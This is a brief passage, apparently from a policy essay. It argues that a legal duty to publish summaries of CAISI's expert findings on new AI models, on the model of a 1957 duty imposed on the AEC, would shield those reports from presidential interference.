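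The arrangement would not by itself protect CAISI from the White House. The most useful added protection would be a legal duty to publish the experts' findings, like the one Congress imposed on the AEC in 1957. CAISI could have, say, 60 days after a model's release to publish a summary with dangerous details removed and send a full copy to Congress. A president could still replace the director, but could not lawfully stop the reports unless Congress changed the law.
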